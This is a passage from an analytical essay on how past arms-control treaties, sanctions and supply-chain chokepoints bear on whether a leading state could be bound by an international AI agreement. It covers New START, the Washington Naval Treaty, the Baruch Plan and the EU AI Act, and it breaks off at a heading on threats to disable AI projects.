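Russian weakness is only part of the explanation. The Bush administration was worried about countries such as North Korea, and it planned a small system that Russia could easily have overwhelmed. President Reagan also wanted a national missile defence in the 1980s and had the same exit clause, but he stayed in the treaty. The technology was not ready, many members of Congress and allied governments opposed leaving, and the Soviet Union could still have responded with more missiles. These reasons are hard to separate, but by 2001 the threat of a Soviet build-up had gone.

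In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal sixteen years earlier. The prospect of such a late response is unlikely to deter many governments from leaving a treaty.

### The end of New START

Russia and the United States continued to limit their long-range weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes the last agreement to do so, New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each country to deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western aims in Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps. He later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump did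 not take up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal limits for the first time in more than half a century.

The agreement lapsed even though each country could retaliate against the other and build more weapons. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads on each side, with about 1,700 deployed. Russian weakness therefore cannot explain the lapse in the way it helps explain what happened in 2002.

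The United States cited China as its reason. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020, according to *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A treaty that holds the United States level with Russia leaves the United States no extra warheads to counter China's.

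Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva gave a less flattering account, telling the state news agency Sputnik that Washington wanted to be free to expand its arsenal (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible because both describe a government that expected to do better without the cap.

The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman was still saying the talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

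Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that no one would be forced to comply. China still rejects three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The declaration could still lead to arms control. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same sentence in 1985, and that it helped prepare the ground for the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991.

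### What exhaustion explains

Exhaustion helped bring about the first three settlements, but it does not explain how long their terms lasted. Spain was ready to break the Utrecht settlement within four years, while the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years between two countries that had never exhausted each other in war. Other states' continuing ability to punish a breach held parties to their promises. Past exhaustion is only one source of that ability, so an undefeated state can in principle be bound.

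A threat also has to be proportionate to the breach. Britain and France could answer Spain's seizure of Sicily with a limited war, but Russia had no comparable answer when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. China would similarly find it hard to use its nuclear weapons as a threat against an American training run that broke an AI agreement. This is one reason some strategists propose threatening sabotage instead.

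New START shows that the ability to retaliate can deter an attack without giving either government a reason to keep a particular limit. Under the earlier compliance formula, each side's outside option also matters, and China's growth made the old cap less attractive to Washington than no cap. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country caught up with them.

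### Whether habit can replace the balance

Some of this history suggests that states keep following rules after the original pressure has gone. They get used to a rule, build their plans around it and come to see it as legitimate, so breaking it would hurt them politically even without that pressure.

The arms agreements offer some support for the idea that habit can keep states within agreed limits. The interim agreement of 1972 expired in 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union said they would continue to observe it. They later said the same about SALT II, which the US Senate never approved, and the United States did not deliberately exceed its limits until November 1986. The United States and Russia likewise said they were observing New START's caps after 2023, with no inspections or exchange of data. In all these cases, however, each side could still have answered a build-up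 with its own, so fear could explain their restraint as well as habit.

A better test is whether an agreement holds after the balance of power behind it has gone. The United States left the ABM Treaty on six months' notice after thirty years under it, and Prussia abolished the German Confederation after about fifty years.

The best evidence for habit comes from the Holy Roman Empire, where tiny territories survived for a century and a half beside neighbours that could easily have annexed them. Imperial law and custom surely helped, but so did the rivalry among Austria, Prussia and France, none of which wanted the others to grow. French victories in the 1790s upset that balance, and in 1803 the larger German states divided up more than a hundred of the small territories. The Empire's own assembly approved the change, although the law that had protected the territories was still in force.

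A habit of compliance probably helps an agreement survive small temptations and periods of weak enforcement, but it has not reliably restrained strong states that saw a large gain in breaking or leaving the agreement. The habit also takes years to form. If AI keeps advancing quickly, the leader could face its largest temptation while an agreement is still new.

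## Leading states that accepted limits without being defeated

When the Second World War ended, no country could have forced the United States to accept limits on its power. Its economy had grown during the war while many others had shrunk or collapsed, and until 1949 it alone had nuclear weapons. Yet between 1944 and 1951 it helped to found the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO. These institutions gave other governments a say in some decisions, and NATO gave its members a promise of military help.

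### Why a winner might tie its own hands

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, gives the best-known explanation of why leading states accept limits. A state that has just won a great war can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will accept. Building an order works only if the weaker states stop fearing that the winner will dominate or abandon them.

The leader therefore offers to give up some freedom by acting through common rules, and in return the weaker states commit themselves to an order whose rules the leader largely wrote. The weaker states also get what Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities", regular chances to argue with the leader before it acts. Institutions provide some of these, and the openness of American politics provides more, because foreign governments can follow the debates in Washington and lobby there. Leaving becomes harder over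 time as governments and companies build their plans around the institutions and more people at home stand to lose if their country withdraws.

The leader accepts limits because it does not expect to stay so strong. In Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters about the book, Henry Nau picks out the key phrase, that the leader starts the postwar period "sitting on a declining power base". Favourable rules let it keep some of its advantages after other states have recovered.

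Whether a leader gains by accepting limits depends on how long it expects its superiority to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dominating the others gives it 10 a year while it is superior and 4 a year after they catch up, whereas an order they accept would give it 7 a year throughout. Over thirty years, the order is worth 210. Domination is worth 180 if the leader's superiority lasts ten years, 210 if it lasts fifteen, and 300 if it lasts all thirty. A leader that expects the others to catch up cannot dominate first and offer the order later on the same terms, because by then they will be strong enough to refuse.

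Ikenberry claims that very unequal power makes such a settlement easier, but in the repeated game the strongest party was the hardest to bind. The results differ because Ikenberry's leading state has a lot to offer now and expects to have less later. A developer that expects automated AI research to make its lead permanent is more like the leader that keeps its position for thirty years, so Ikenberry's argument gives it no reason to restrain itself.

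Ikenberry also thinks binding institutions work best between democracies, and he blames the limited results of the 1815 settlement on the undemocratic governments that took part. His argument therefore applies better to an AI agreement between the United States and its allies than to one between the United States and China.

### Whether institutions restrain a leader when it matters

Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) praised Ikenberry's book but doubted its central idea, that institutions can restrain a leading state. Schweller argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states." A leading state can use an institution it controls to bind weaker members, and it can ignore one it does not control. Ikenberry had pointed out that the rich democracies did not unite against the United States after the Cold War, despite its enormous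 power. Schweller answered that they trusted American intentions and would have done so without the institutions.

Robert Jervis agreed that an institution will not stop a major power at the moment of decision, but he thought it could change beforehand what the power wants and is able to do. He gave the example of chemical weapons, which the armed forces of Britain, Germany and the United States neglected between the wars, so their leaders had less reason to use them in the Second World War. He also thought West Germany had stayed without nuclear weapons largely because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. But Jervis found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry on the United States, which is powerful and insular enough to resist much of this influence.

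Schweller replied that such a theory is very hard to disprove, since its supporters can always say that the leader would have broken more rules without the institutions. He proposed a test. If Jervis is right, states should stray from the rules less often over time, even while the leader declines.

Ikenberry has since qualified his argument. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry 2019) reconsiders it in light of the Iraq War and the first Trump administration, as does a new preface to the book, also printed in its Polish edition, *Po zwycięstwie*. The preface separates a strong version of the argument, in which institutions prevent the United States from making drastic breaks, from a weak version, in which it can break the rules but loses legitimacy and cooperation if it does. After the Iraq War, the weak version looked more plausible to him. He also concedes that the theory neglected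 domestic politics, because he had assumed that the leading state would always want to shape the world around it.

Two details in Ikenberry's preface bear on the AI case. Some officials under President George W. Bush thought American dominance might sustain itself, and Ikenberry notes that partners and legitimacy are worth much less to a government that believes this. His best example of binding is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France put German heavy industry under shared control, but Germany had just lost a war.

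Some critics doubt that the United States accepted much restraint. The American Prospect's *Waning American World* lists times before 2001 when it ignored international institutions, including its unilateral exit from the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system in the early 1970s, the invasions of Grenada and Panama, and the bombing of Kosovo without UN approval. Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, argues that American leaders did not set out to build a liberal order in the 1940s, and that peace eventually came from an understanding with the Soviet Union based on respect for Soviet power. If he is right, even the postwar settlement owed much to a rival that could retaliate.

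### The Washington Naval Treaty

Arms treaties are a harder test than general institutions, because one can count what the leader gave up. In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, and by 1921 American yards were building most of them. The full set would have given the United States the most powerful fleet in the world. Britain was deep in debt after the First World War, and Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its navy, so neither could have kept up for long.

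In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), fifteen of them unfinished. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) required the powers to abandon their building programmes and capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships.

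| Power | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The delegations bargained over the exceptions ship by ship. According to Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, the United States finished two ships that were over 90% complete, and Britain, which had none under construction, was allowed to build two. The cuts were still real, since the US Navy had to give up another battleship, the *Washington*, when it was about three-quarters built, and sank it as a target in 1924.

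The United States could outbuild its rivals but had little desire to. World War I was over, voters wanted lower taxes, and in May 1921 the Senate voted 74 to 0 to ask the president to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan. Without a treaty, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes could not count on having the world's largest fleet, because Congress might have refused to pay to finish the ships under construction. The American alternative to a treaty was therefore much worse than the country's shipbuilding capacity suggested.

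Hughes also got a good deal. Weapons and Warfare lists equality with Britain, a fixed margin over Japan and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance among the American gains. American codebreakers helped him by reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, which showed that Japan would settle for 60% of the American total if it could not get 70%. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says that in return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to turn their Pacific islands into bases from which to challenge Japan. This may have been the larger American concession. The promise covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, so an American fleet would have had to fight Japan thousands of miles from its nearest major base.

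The treaty had no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for battleships. A battleship took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign naval attachés could watch from outside. If Japan had started extra ships, the United States would have had time to start more. Cheating therefore offered little chance of a decisive advantage, even without an agreed punishment.

The navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited each cruiser's size but not how many a navy could have. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruiser fleets of the three largest navies. It also extended the pause in replacing battleships to the end of 1936, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

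Japan ended the system. Many of its naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain. When they refused, it gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. That year the American, British and French governments signed a successor treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which limited the size of ships but not of fleets. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the old limit.

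The United States kept to the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty for fourteen years, in part because Congress did not even fund all the ships the treaty allowed. The treaty lapsed because it fixed Japan in third place, which Japan would not accept indefinitely. For the same reason, a cap on training compute that preserved the American lead might be easier for the United States to keep than for China.

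### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up the atomic bomb. The United States had perhaps nine bombs, and no other country had any. Under his plan an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in the production of nuclear energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect countries for secret work. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

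Under the offer, the states would first agree on the controls and put them into operation. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its remaining technical knowledge, in stages. Five days after the offer, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A convention would ban the bomb at once, and every state would destroy its stock within three months of the ban coming into force. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

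Each side asked the other to take the risk of going first. Under the American plan, Soviet leaders would have opened their territory to inspectors and given up their own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. The United States could then have declared the controls inadequate and kept its weapons, after the Soviet Union had already lost time and secrecy. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly on the bomb with no way to find out whether anyone was building bombs in secret.

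Smaller steps could have reduced these risks but not removed the American advantage in knowledge. Even with no bombs left, the United States would have known how to make them, and in a crisis it would probably have had new ones years before anyone else. The Soviet Union could match this knowledge only by building its own bomb.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about how serious the American offer was. President Truman had told Baruch not to give up the weapon until the rest of the world was unable to arm, and the US Navy tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and would very likely have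 refused a more generous plan too. So the episode is weak evidence that a better order of disarmament steps would have worked. It does show that when the leading state would disarm last, its rival can be unable to tell a sincere offer from an insincere one.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States had produced and stored several agents, including anthrax and tularaemia, and had tested ways of spreading them over large areas. It had destroyed the stocks by 1973. The main production plant, in Arkansas, became a laboratory for research on toxic substances, and part of the weapons centre at Fort Detrick became a cancer institute.

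The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. They took days to work, depended on the weather and could infect the side that used them, so most American commanders had no clear plan for using them. The country could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers also worried about proliferation, because germs are a cheap way for a poor country to threaten a rich one, and American research was showing others how to do it. Since the United States already had nuclear weapons, the most expensive kind, it had good reason to discourage a cheap alternative.

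The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became part of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

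People who worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme later said that many of them had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The American renunciation was genuine, but without inspections it did not convince the people who most needed convincing. The United States did not restart its own programme when it learned of the Soviet breach, which suggests that it had disarmed because it no longer wanted the weapons. A government seems very unlikely to respond as calmly to news that a rival had secretly trained a far more capable AI.

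### Limits that the United States refused

The United States has turned down other limits that most governments accepted. In 1998 it was one of seven states that voted against the treaty founding the International Criminal Court, while 120 voted for it. The court can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, so it could prosecute American soldiers or officials without American consent. President Clinton signed the treaty in his last weeks in office, but President Bush announced in 2002 that the United States would not join. His government persuaded about a hundred countries to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

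The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, more than all other countries combined, so a test ban would have preserved its lead in knowledge, as the Washington treaty preserved its lead over Japan. The Senate nevertheless rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need tests to keep its own warheads reliable. Approval needs a two-thirds majority, so just over a third of senators can block a treaty even if it favours their country. The United States still carried out no explosive tests for more than three decades after 1992, behaving much as the treaty would have required without taking on the legal obligation.

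Since January 2025 the United States has also left bodies it had belonged to for decades. President Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and both took effect in January 2026. That month he ordered the government to leave 66 more international organisations, about half connected to the UN. They included the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

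These exits count against the strong version of Ikenberry's argument. Under his theory, leaving the WHO after more than seventy years should have been difficult and damaging for the United States. When the country joined in 1948, Congress set two conditions for leaving: a year's notice and payment of all dues. The government gave the notice but left without paying what it owed. The weak version does better, because leaving has done some harm. In May 2025 China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, and it will probably gain influence there as the United States loses it. But this kind of harm builds up slowly and falls largely on later governments.

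The list of 66 did not include the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, or the IMF, where it has enough votes to block major decisions. Schweller would expect roughly this pattern, in which a leader keeps the institutions it controls.

### Whether treaties change what states do

States keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that threats of punishment do little to explain this. Sanctions are costly, and governments seldom use them. The Chayeses thought that most breaches come from vague rules, a lack of money or skilled staff, or delays in changing national practice, so clearer rules, open reporting and practical help would do more good than penalties.

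George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. If a laboratory plans no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP this year, it can comply perfectly with a cap at 10²⁷ for the year without changing its plans. Downs and his colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise do. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment has to be. A good record under shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that a deep one could work without enforcement.

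The Chayeses accepted that states sign treaties that suit them, but argued that a state's interests are not fixed before negotiations begin. Years of negotiation lead ministries to study the problem, bring in new experts and appoint officials to carry out the treaty. The Chayeses also argued that a modern state needs to be a member in good standing of many organisations, so a reputation for breaking rules hurts it in all of them. This argument resembles Jervis's defence of institutions, and both are weaker when applied to the United States, because a bad reputation does less harm to it than to most states.

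Researchers have tested whether agreements change states' behaviour by studying an IMF rule against restricting certain foreign payments, which members can formally accept or put off. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein reanalysed the question in 2005 and found that most of the difference came from which countries chose to accept it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they compared countries that had been similar beforehand. The rule therefore probably changed behaviour somewhat, though by less than the raw comparison suggests. Currency rules are also a mild test, since nobody expects to gain lasting dominance by breaking them.

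The American renunciation of 1969 was shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues, because the convention required the United States to do only what it had already decided to do. The Washington treaty is harder to classify, because it was deep compared with the programme of 1916 but much shallower compared with what Congress would have paid for in the 1920s.

### What the real cuts had in common

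In 1922 and 1969 the United States destroyed weapons it had already paid for. Both times, important people at home no longer wanted to pay for the advantage or did not think it was worth having. AI differs because private companies pay for most frontier development. Congress could end the naval race by refusing to fund it, but to slow these companies it would have to pass a law restricting something their investors want.

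When the United States agreed to limit its navy in the 1920s, it was still protected by two oceans and a fleet as large as any other. When it renounced biological weapons in 1969, it still had nuclear weapons. A government that believes AI will decide every other kind of military contest would have no such protection if it stopped developing AI, unless its rivals stopped at the same time.

If a rival had secretly broken the limits on battleships or biological weapons, the harm would have been limited. Battleships were slow to build and hard to hide, and American commanders expected biological weapons to be of little use to anyone. The Baruch Plan dealt with the atomic bomb, which was decisive and could be built in secret, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept limits first. Advanced AI seems more like the bomb in this respect, although the data centres that train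 it are easier to find than a small laboratory.

Neither cut relied only on the leading state's continued goodwill. Once the *Washington* had been sunk and the Arkansas plant had new occupants, a president who changed his mind would have needed money from Congress and years of work to regain what the country had given up. The legal right to leave a treaty is less useful to a leading state that has already dismantled what it would need after leaving.

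## Pressure from weaker states: trade measures and threats to disable AI projects

States that are far behind in AI can still hurt the leader, because American AI companies depend on foreign factories, materials and customers. Weaker states could make breaching an agreement more expensive, for example by closing their markets to the leader's companies. They could also make a breach less likely to succeed, for example by cutting off the supply of chips or damaging a data centre.

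In the earlier example of a breach that could end the contest, the stronger party breaks the agreement if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 7%. Sanctions that cut its outside option from 2.5 to 1 would raise this threshold to 22%. But if the party saw a 50% chance of winning, sanctions would have to reduce its outside option to −4, a cut of more than twice the 3 it gets from complying. They would have to be this harsh because a winner can ignore them, so they only hurt a party whose attempt fails. Measures that lower the chance of winning do not have this weakness.

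### What American AI companies need from abroad

The chip supply chain has more than 50 points where a single region controls over 65% of the world market, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The Netherlands' ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Chatham House describes this position as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia designs, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that goes next to them.

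The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| What the leader needs | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | A year or more, or sooner if ASML also stopped repairs | Much of ASML's income, and probably American retaliation |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan | Months | Its main export industry, and perhaps American military protection |
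| Fast memory | South Korea | Months, though the American firm Micron could fill part of the gap | Large export losses and strain on its alliance with Washington |
| Rare earths and gallium | China | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Small lost sales, but a renewed trade war |
| Foreign customers | EU and other large markets | At once for revenue, slowly for research | Loss of access to the best AI |

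An embargo on new chips would leave the leader's existing chips running. The Institute for Progress estimates that American labs have sixteen times as much compute as Chinese labs. If that is right, and the American total stopped growing while the Chinese total doubled every year, China would need four years to catch up, and American researchers could spend those years improving their methods. An embargo would therefore have to start long before the leader was ready to break out.

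The Netherlands also has less leverage than its monopoly on EUV machines suggests. Most of the machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch could not cut off the supply of chips to American labs without denying machines to two friendly countries. The machines need a light source made in California, which the US government could withhold in return.

Bond University nevertheless credits the Netherlands with "extraordinary power" over the rivalry between the United States and China. *Challenges to Chokepoints* is more cautious, noting that nobody has tested how far middle powers (states that do not lead in frontier AI but hold markets, materials or parts of the chip supply chain) can use such positions. It examines the talks of 2022–24, in which the United States asked the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China. The government agreed to restrict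 these sales, despite the cost to the country's most valuable company. In that case the leading state used the Dutch chokepoint against its rival.

The United States has other ways to put pressure on its suppliers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that American export rules can cover equipment made abroad with American technology. It also describes a June 2026 US order requiring Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A country whose businesses and public services run on American AI would have to expect a similar loss of access if it joined an embargo.

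### China's mineral controls

China has used its control of supplies against the United States more openly than any other country. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American limits on chip sales. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

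In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China put export controls on seven rare earths. Manufacturers use these metals in the strong magnets inside motors and guided weapons. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that May because the controls had left it short of magnets.

In September 2025 the United States extended its export limits to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Both sides then shelved these measures under a trade truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down.

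The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the 2024 ban by two months, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

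China got tariff relief and a pause in some restrictions, but not the best American chips. A few days before Trump visited Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese firms from using them there. China threatened countermeasures, then extended its suspension anyway. Its threats may still have had some effect, since CNA cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits.

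Beijing has its own reasons not to impose new controls on rare earths. They would end the truce, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a Chinese government that wants to keep a friendly president on its side while others in Washington push for more restrictions. Each use also weakens the controls, because customers look for other suppliers. After China withheld rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

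China's controls are the best evidence that a weaker state can push back against the United States. But China was asking for a small concession, the suspension of a recent rule. An AI agreement would require the United States to give up an advantage that many of its leaders consider decisive.

### Europe's power over its market

The European Union makes few of the chips that AI companies need, but it has some 450 million consumers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. Companies that make the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell the company to restrict the model in Europe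 or take it off the market.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion. That is enough to make it hire more safety staff or publish more test results, but a company that expected to win the race to superintelligence would probably pay the fine.

Losing the European market would cost a developer more, but it would not stop the dangerous work. The AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, and it exempts military and national security uses. A company could withdraw its products from Europe and keep training models in Texas. The lost revenue might slow it down if it relied on that money to buy chips, but investors or its own government could replace the money.

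The EU would also have to be willing to use these powers against American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. European companies that build their products on American models would also oppose a ban.

### How often sanctions work

Economic sanctions usually fail when the sender wants a major change of policy. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues studied nearly 200 attempts, most from the twentieth century, and judged about a third at least partly successful. Sanctions worked about half the time when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30% of the time when it wanted a major one.

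Even these figures may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, the sender had used force or the target had never really given in. But a list of sanctions also leaves out threats that succeeded without being carried out.

Most of these cases also make the weaker states' chances against a dominant AI developer look better than they are, because the country imposing sanctions usually had an economy many times larger than the target's. The most famous attempt to sanction the United States was the Arab oil embargo of October 1973. Oil prices nearly quadrupled, and American drivers queued for petrol. The embargo helped lead the United States to broker an Israeli pullback from the Suez Canal, but the United States kept arming Israel, and the producers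 lifted the embargo in March 1974 although Israel still held most of the land they wanted it to give up.

Trade pressure once made the United States keep a promise. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing products from states that Bush needed to win in the next election. He lifted the steel tariffs within a month, more than a year before they were due to end. But this was a small concession, and many American manufacturers also wanted the tariffs removed. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

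Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) offers a reason why America's allies might be more successful than China at pressuring it. A government that expects more conflict with the state imposing sanctions worries that giving in now will weaken it in the next dispute, so it resists even when resisting harms it. It has less to fear from giving in to a friend. If Drezner is right, Washington would accept limits demanded by Japan and the Netherlands more readily than the same limits demanded by China. But America's allies are also the states that depend on it most, which makes it harder for them to apply pressure.

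### Keeping a coalition together

Several countries acting together could apply more pressure than one, but only if their governments can withstand American pressure to give in. Suppose an embargo works only if five governments all keep to it, and each independently has a 90% chance of resisting. The chance that all five resist is 59%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to 33%. An embargo is more likely to hold where one country controls an input that nobody else can supply, because then only that country has to resist.

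The United States could offer embargo members rewards as well as threaten them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how great powers might grant middle powers exclusive access to their AI in return for resources or manufacturing capacity. The first country to leave an embargo would get the best terms, so each member would have a reason to leave before the others. In a 2000 study, Drezner found that multilateral sanctions often fail because members drift away, and that coalitions do better when an international organisation supports them. This suggests setting up such an organisation before a crisis, with shared funds for members that suffer retaliation.

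Some campaigners want middle powers to form a coalition that would prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They argue that otherwise a middle power that cannot compete in the race will have to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence. Members would share the burden of retaliation and face heavy penalties for leaving. Critics reply that Washington could put pressure on each member separately. The campaigners accept that this is a real problem and that the plan needs governments to be deeply worried about superintelligence, since few would otherwise risk their trade and defence.

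Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should use their leverage over the United States to secure a share of the benefits of AI rather than to restrain the country's AI development. The United States needs them to beat China, so under Forethought's plan they would help it win in return for that share. This is easier to imagine than an embargo, because Washington could agree to it without slowing down. But the plan depends on a close race. If the United States no longer feared China, it would have less reason to reward its allies for their help, and they would lose their bargaining power just when they needed it to make the winner keep its promises.

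### What a court can do

A weaker state could also take the leader to court. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for arming the Contra rebels against Nicaragua's government and helping to mine its harbours. The International Court of Justice decided that it could hear the case. The United States then stopped taking part in the case, and in 1985 it withdrew its general consent to be sued there.

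In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* that the United States had broken international law, and ordered it to stop and to pay compensation. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so. That October, eleven Council members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then passed a similar but non-binding resolution by 94 votes to 3.

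Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year. It stopped military aid in 1988, after the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened President Reagan and peace talks had begun in Central America. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped its claim for compensation. The judgment probably embarrassed the United States and helped the U.S. government's domestic critics, but it did not change U.S. policy in the short run.

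A ruling against a dominant AI developer would face the same veto, but it could still make other kinds of pressure easier. When a state breaks a treaty, international law lets the states it has injured suspend some of their obligations towards it, such as trade commitments, until it complies. A clear finding that the developer had broken the treaty would give hesitant governments legal grounds for sanctions and make it harder for the developer to accuse them of starting the dispute.

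### Threats to disable AI projects

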